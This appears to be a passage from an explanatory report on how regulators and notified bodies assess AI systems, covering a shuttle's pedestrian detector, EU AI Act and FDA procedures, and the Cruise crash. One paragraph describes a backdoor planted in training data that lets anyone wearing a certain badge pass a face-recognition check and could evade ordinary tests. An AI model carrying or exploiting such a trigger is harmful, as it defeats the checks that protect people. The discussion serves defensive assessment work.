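| Argument | The test evenings resemble the planned service, the developers never saw the test images, and the whole interval lies below 2%. |
| Evidence | The 6,000 scored recordings, an analysis plan dated before the test, the checksum of the tested model, and a check for overlooked pedestrians with a heat-sensing camera. |
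| Remaining doubt | Encounters on the same evening may be alike, the test included only four wheelchair users, and the town may change its street lamps. |

The evidence supports the claim only if the argument holds. The interval treats the encounters as independent, although 40 came from each evening. If the similarity r between encounters on the same evening is 0.05, the formula given earlier reduces the 6,000 encounters to an effective number of about 2,030. The upper end of the interval then rises to 2.1% and the detector fails, though it would still pass if r were 0.02. An assessor should therefore ask how the maker estimated r, a question that someone reading only the results table might miss.

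This claim supports the larger claim that the shuttle stops in time for pedestrians at night, which also needs evidence about the brakes and the delay before they act. That larger claim in turn supports the conclusion that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk. If the hazard analysis behind the 2% limit left out children stepping from behind parked vans, even a perfect test of the detector would not fill that gap in the case.

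### Following an assessor through the file

An assessor first checks that the evidence concerns the right system and the right use. The checksum of the tested model should match that of the model file in the shuttle. If the town's draft timetable includes a stop on an unlit street, which the operational design domain (ODD) excludes, the maker and the town have to resolve the conflict before the assessor examines miss rates.

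The assessor then traces the claim to the raw results by opening recordings and scoring them again. Even a few scoring errors could matter. If nine of the 5,910 pedestrians scored as detected were actually missed, the upper end of the interval would exceed 2%. A random sample of 300 recordings has only a 37% chance of including at least one of those nine, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,700 recordings. The assessor can find errors more efficiently by checking where they are likely, for example at detections with low scores, people in dark clothing and cases on which two annotators disagreed.

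An audit of the company can reveal whether staff did what the file describes. For example, the access log may show that a developer opened the test images two weeks before the test. The monitoring plan authorises the safety manager to stop the night service, so the assessor can also ask the manager to demonstrate how. If the manager has to call three colleagues to find out, the written procedure offers little protection.

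Exclusions need particular attention because they never appear in the results. Suppose the maker left out ten evenings on which the camera lens was dirty, treating them as faulty recordings. The detector missed 20 of 400 pedestrians on those evenings. With those evenings included, it missed 110 of 6,400, or 1.7%, and the upper end of the interval is again 2.1%. Lenses will get dirty in service, and the maker's ODD table has no row for dirt, so the maker had no good reason to leave those evenings out.

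If doubts remain, the assessor can ask the maker to repeat a test, commission one from a laboratory or run its own. The authority then approves the use, restricts it, asks for more evidence or refuses. If dirt is the only problem, it might approve use on dry nights, on condition that the shuttle detects a dirty lens and stops. If nobody at the company can explain why the ten evenings are missing, refusing would be more sensible, because the other tables may have similar gaps.

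### What a notified body may demand

The AI Act gives notified bodies a sequence of increasingly intrusive powers. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, which predates the 2026 amendments, the provider applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it has not filed the same application with another. The body then examines the technical documentation. Where relevant to its task, it must receive full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary.

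The body may also require further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". It can obtain access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking conformity, found them insufficient and given reasons for its request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply.

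Suppose a company seeks approval for a system that identifies people by their faces at a stadium entrance, and the notified body doubts the system's results for people over 70. The body can inspect the test images for that age group, ask for more and run its own comparison. This should usually settle the matter without access to the model's parameters.

Requiring an assessing body to try everything else before looking inside the model makes more sense for ordinary errors than for tampering. If someone had planted a pattern in the training data that makes the system accept anyone wearing a certain badge, tests with ordinary faces would probably miss it. Looking inside the model might not reveal it either, but under this restriction the body may never be allowed to look.

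If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate and may attach conditions; otherwise it must refuse and give detailed reasons. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again, and adding a warning to the instructions is not enough. Article 45 of the Act also requires notified bodies to tell one another about refusals, which makes it harder for a provider to try one body after another.

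After issuing the certificate, the body periodically audits the quality management system and may retest the AI system during an audit. It must have access to the premises where the provider designs and tests the AI system. The provider must report any intended change that could affect compliance. Under the amended Article 43, the powers over data, tests and models also apply to AI in products such as medical devices, but the Annex VII paragraph on changes to the system does not, so the product's own law governs those changes.

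### Track and road tests for vehicles

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on automated vehicles relies on "targeted spot checks and tests". Its original wording requires the manufacturer to supply a short information document and a formal package explaining the design and the safety concept. Confidential analyses, including the detailed hazard analysis, may stay at the manufacturer's premises, where the authority can inspect them. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder for an official to return to the analysis after a crash. The manufacturer must keep the analysis for ten years after production of the vehicle type ends.

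After reading the documents, the authority selects functions the manufacturer has described and tests them on a track with no faults present. It also checks the vehicle's overall behaviour in real traffic, including whether it obeys traffic rules. According to Sidley, the new UN rules will similarly allow authorities to require demonstrations, audits or more tests. Draft guidance on these rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes approaches to confirmatory testing, which checks the manufacturer's evidence without replacing it.

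A confirmatory test can expose a file that badly understates the miss rate, but it may not expose one that understates it slightly. Suppose the authority stages 200 encounters on dry nights and decides to investigate if the detector misses seven or more. If the true miss rate is 1.5%, as the maker reports, the chance of an unnecessary investigation is about 3%. If the true rate is 6%, the test will trigger an investigation 96% of the time. But if the true rate is 3%, twice the reported rate and above the limit, the test will trigger one only 39% of the time.

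The authority should therefore test the system in situations that the documents leave in doubt. A test with ten people in dark coats at the worst-lit crossing might be more informative than one with another hundred people under good lamps, as long as nobody treats the result as an estimate of the average miss rate.

### Harmonised standards in late 2026

A harmonised standard can give assessors a way to measure something that the law describes only as "appropriate". *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an article by the law firm CMS, describes prEN 18286, an October 2025 draft standard on quality management that turns Article 17 into procedures companies can follow and auditors can check.

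By July 2026 this was the only AI Act standard to have passed its formal vote. It helps little with the stadium system's errors because it covers how a company works rather than how accurate its systems are. The drafts on bias and data quality are very unlikely to be ready by December, because their public consultation was to start in September at the earliest, such consultations normally take about twelve weeks, and experts then have to work through the comments.

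Standards organisations are also working on how assessments are carried out. VDE, a German technology organisation, describes a forthcoming standard, prEN 18285, that would set out the phases of an assessment, the types of evidence for each requirement and the roles of provider and assessor. iTeh Standards' listing *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* describes a European technical report on gaps in existing certification schemes and how EN ISO/IEC 17065, the general standard for product certifiers, could apply to high-risk AI.

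Without harmonised standards, Annex IV requires a provider to describe in detail how it has met each requirement and to list any other standards it used. An assessor can then compare the file with international standards, sector rules and published research. National guidance may also help. The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains the procedure for different types of system. Two notified bodies could still reach different decisions on the same file, because each has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is appropriate.

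The European Union's 2026 amendments are meant to reduce overlapping work. The Commission must request standards that help companies meet the AI Act and product laws together. A system that meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The provider still needs its own argument for the system's accuracy and robustness.

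Guidance on the UN driving rules is unfinished too. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) includes reports that some countries wanted the text early, while others worried about disrupting national consultations. In September, the responsible working party submitted a revised draft for possible adoption in March 2027. The FDA, by contrast, already recognises many consensus standards for medical devices. It recommends that a company declaring conformity with one also supply the supporting documents.

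### Bought-in components and general-purpose models

An applicant that buys part of its system may be unable to answer an assessor's questions. Suppose a company uses another company's language model to build a program that ranks job applications. It can test how the program ranks applicants, but it may not know what text the supplier trained the model on, whether that text included the test cases, or which weaknesses the supplier has already found. If the company can access the model only over the internet, it also cannot give the assessor the model's parameters.

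Annex IV requires the hiring company to explain how it used, integrated or modified the pre-trained model. Under Article 25(4), as amended by the European Union in 2026, it must also have a written agreement with the supplier on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A sensible agreement would fix the model version and require the supplier to give notice before changing it, since an update could invalidate the hiring company's tests.

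Article 25(2) covers a different case, in which a company takes over an existing AI system and becomes the provider of a high-risk one, for example by changing its purpose. A recruitment firm might turn a general office assistant into a tool for rejecting applicants. The original provider must then cooperate closely with the firm. The 2026 amendments spell out that this includes, where relevant:

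- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

These duties could save an applicant from rediscovering problems the original provider already knows about. If the provider has found that the assistant undervalues CVs with career breaks, the recruitment firm can test for that first. But a provider that never looked for such a weakness cannot disclose it. The text also does not define "targeted" access, which could mean anything from a few hundred free queries to a copy of the model.

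The exemption for providers that have clearly ruled out high-risk use is fair to companies that cannot foresee or supervise every use, but it gives suppliers a reason to rule out high-risk use in every contract. A recruitment firm that ignored such a clause would still have to prove compliance, and it could not excuse a missing test by saying that the supplier had not provided the information.

The FDA is still deciding how to examine devices built on such models. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describes the agency's idea as a competency-based approach. Judging what a device can do is appealing when its maker does not know how the underlying model was trained, but the assessor then depends on the choice of tasks, and a general-purpose model can fail in ways those tasks do not cover. According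 to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice.

### What public FDA records disclose

Researchers have compared these demands with what companies disclose when the FDA authorises a device. The FDA publishes a summary for most authorised devices but keeps much of the submission confidential. Most devices in the studies below reached the market through the 510(k) route, for which the applicant usually writes the summary.

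*Generalizability of FDA-Approved Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the records of 903 devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Of those 505, only 8% had a prospective study, in which researchers plan the test before collecting the cases. About 29% of the 505 gave data by sex and 23% addressed age groups, or 16% and 13% of all 903 devices.

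*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) reports that a similar share of devices, 7.7% of 691, had prospective studies. Only 24% of the summaries gave the device's sensitivity, so at most 24% could have included a confidence interval for it.

*How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed 130 devices and found no public report of a test at more than one site for 93 of them. Only four had a prospective study, and 17 had a report that the applicant had considered performance in demographic subgroups.

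These figures cover only publicly available information, and the FDA may have received more. The records that Windecker and colleagues examined partly distinguish missing evidence from unpublished evidence. For 218 devices (24%), the summary stated that the applicant had conducted no clinical performance study. For another 180 (20%), it neither reported a study nor said that there was none, so a reader cannot tell which applies. When a summary reports a study without subgroup results, it is also unclear whether those results are missing or unpublished.

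An FDA-approved product may have been tested in other ways even if it is described as having had no clinical studies. For example, engineers can check software that measures distances in an image against objects of known size, without following any patients. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a device sees the public summary, so it cannot use evidence that only the FDA received to find out whether anyone tested the device on patients like its own.

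The FDA authorised all of these devices before it issued its January 2025 draft, so the gaps do not show that companies ignored it. The draft proposes a fuller public summary and includes an example with a model card, which briefly describes a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. If the FDA finalises that advice and companies follow it, later studies should find fewer gaps. Nobody could run a comparable study on the technical documentation the EU requires, because providers give it to authorities and notified bodies but do not publish it.

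### Two decisions on automated cars

Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in December 2021. The system drives the car but requires a person to be ready to take over. The approval allowed its use only in heavy traffic on suitable motorways at no more than 60 km/h, which was then the limit in the UN regulation for such systems. In December 2024 the authority approved a version for speeds up to 95 km/h. The public announcements described where drivers could use the system but not how often it had failed in tests, so outsiders could not check the evidence behind the restrictions.

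California's treatment of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, shows why an assessor needs complete records. In August 2023, after several crashes, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise halve its fleet while the department investigated. On 2 October another car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres.

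The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, the company had at first shown officials video only up to the initial stop. Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. In 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

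The missing seconds of video showed that the car had carried out a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk without recognising that a person was underneath the car. This was the most important evidence for anyone assessing the runtime safeguard. An official who saw only the collision might have blamed the other driver and investigated no further.

### Criticisms of assessing bodies

Applicants choose most of the evidence, and an assessor reading a well-written file may not notice what is missing. The powers to inspect raw data and commission tests partly address this, but only if assessors have time to use them. An authority could also keep a secret set of test cases. It would have to replace them regularly, because companies would learn something from every failed attempt, and it would need different cases for each camera and town.

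Another danger of safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after air-to-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard. Those responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. When the contractor handed over its work, it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified.

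Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, concentrating them on the risks, and renaming them "risk cases". For the shuttle, the authority could ask a separate team to write the best argument that the vehicle will hit someone within a year, and require the maker to answer it. Such a team might have asked about dirty lenses before anyone deleted the data from the ten evenings. This matters more under the new UN rules, because a maker with a weak argument no longer has to pass a long list of fixed tests as well.

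A notified body that depends on fees also has a reason to keep its customers happy, and under Annex VII those customers choose it. Its audits may reveal little. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the notified body TÜV Rheinland audited its quality system, and PIP staff hid the evidence before announced visits. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law then in force placed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced inspections or examine devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem.

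The EU's newer medical device rules require unannounced audits at least once every five years, but Annex VII of the AI Act calls for periodic audits and does not mention unannounced ones. When the AI Office is responsible for an assessment, the Commission selects the notified body and the provider still pays. Extending that arrangement to other systems would reduce the conflict of interest created when providers choose their own assessors, though companies could have to wait for the selected body.

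Public authorities can face similar pressure if manufacturers can choose which country grants approval. According to session reports published by GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked whether authorities that receive another country's approval would also have the powers in one paragraph of the draft UN regulation. The United Kingdom's representative answered that only the authority granting the approval would have them. The countries that accept the approval therefore depend heavily on how carefully that authority did its work.

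Few people understand machine learning, statistics and a clinical field such as intensive care well enough to examine a medical file, and companies can usually pay them more than a regulator can. The 2026 amendments let a notified body apply once for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law provides for this, which saves paperwork but does not train more assessors. Authorities can share specialists, hire outside laboratories, and send scarce experts only the few claims on which a decision depends. Without such help, an assessor may check only that every required document exists.

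Industry groups worry instead that assessors will ask for too much. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would benefit from faster approval, but delays can also lead to deaths.

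Suppose a sepsis program would save ten lives a month if it works and cause five deaths a month if it does not, and the assessors put the chance that it works at 80%. Approving it immediately would save seven lives a month on average. Waiting six months for a study that settled the question would mean 42 fewer lives saved during the delay. After that, the study would save one more life a month on average than immediate approval, because a harmful program would be kept out. With these invented figures, the study is worthwhile only if hospitals would otherwise use the program for more than four years without noticing the harm. If the chance that it works were only 50%, immediate approval would save 2.5 lives a month on average, and the study would make up for the lives lost to the delay within a year.
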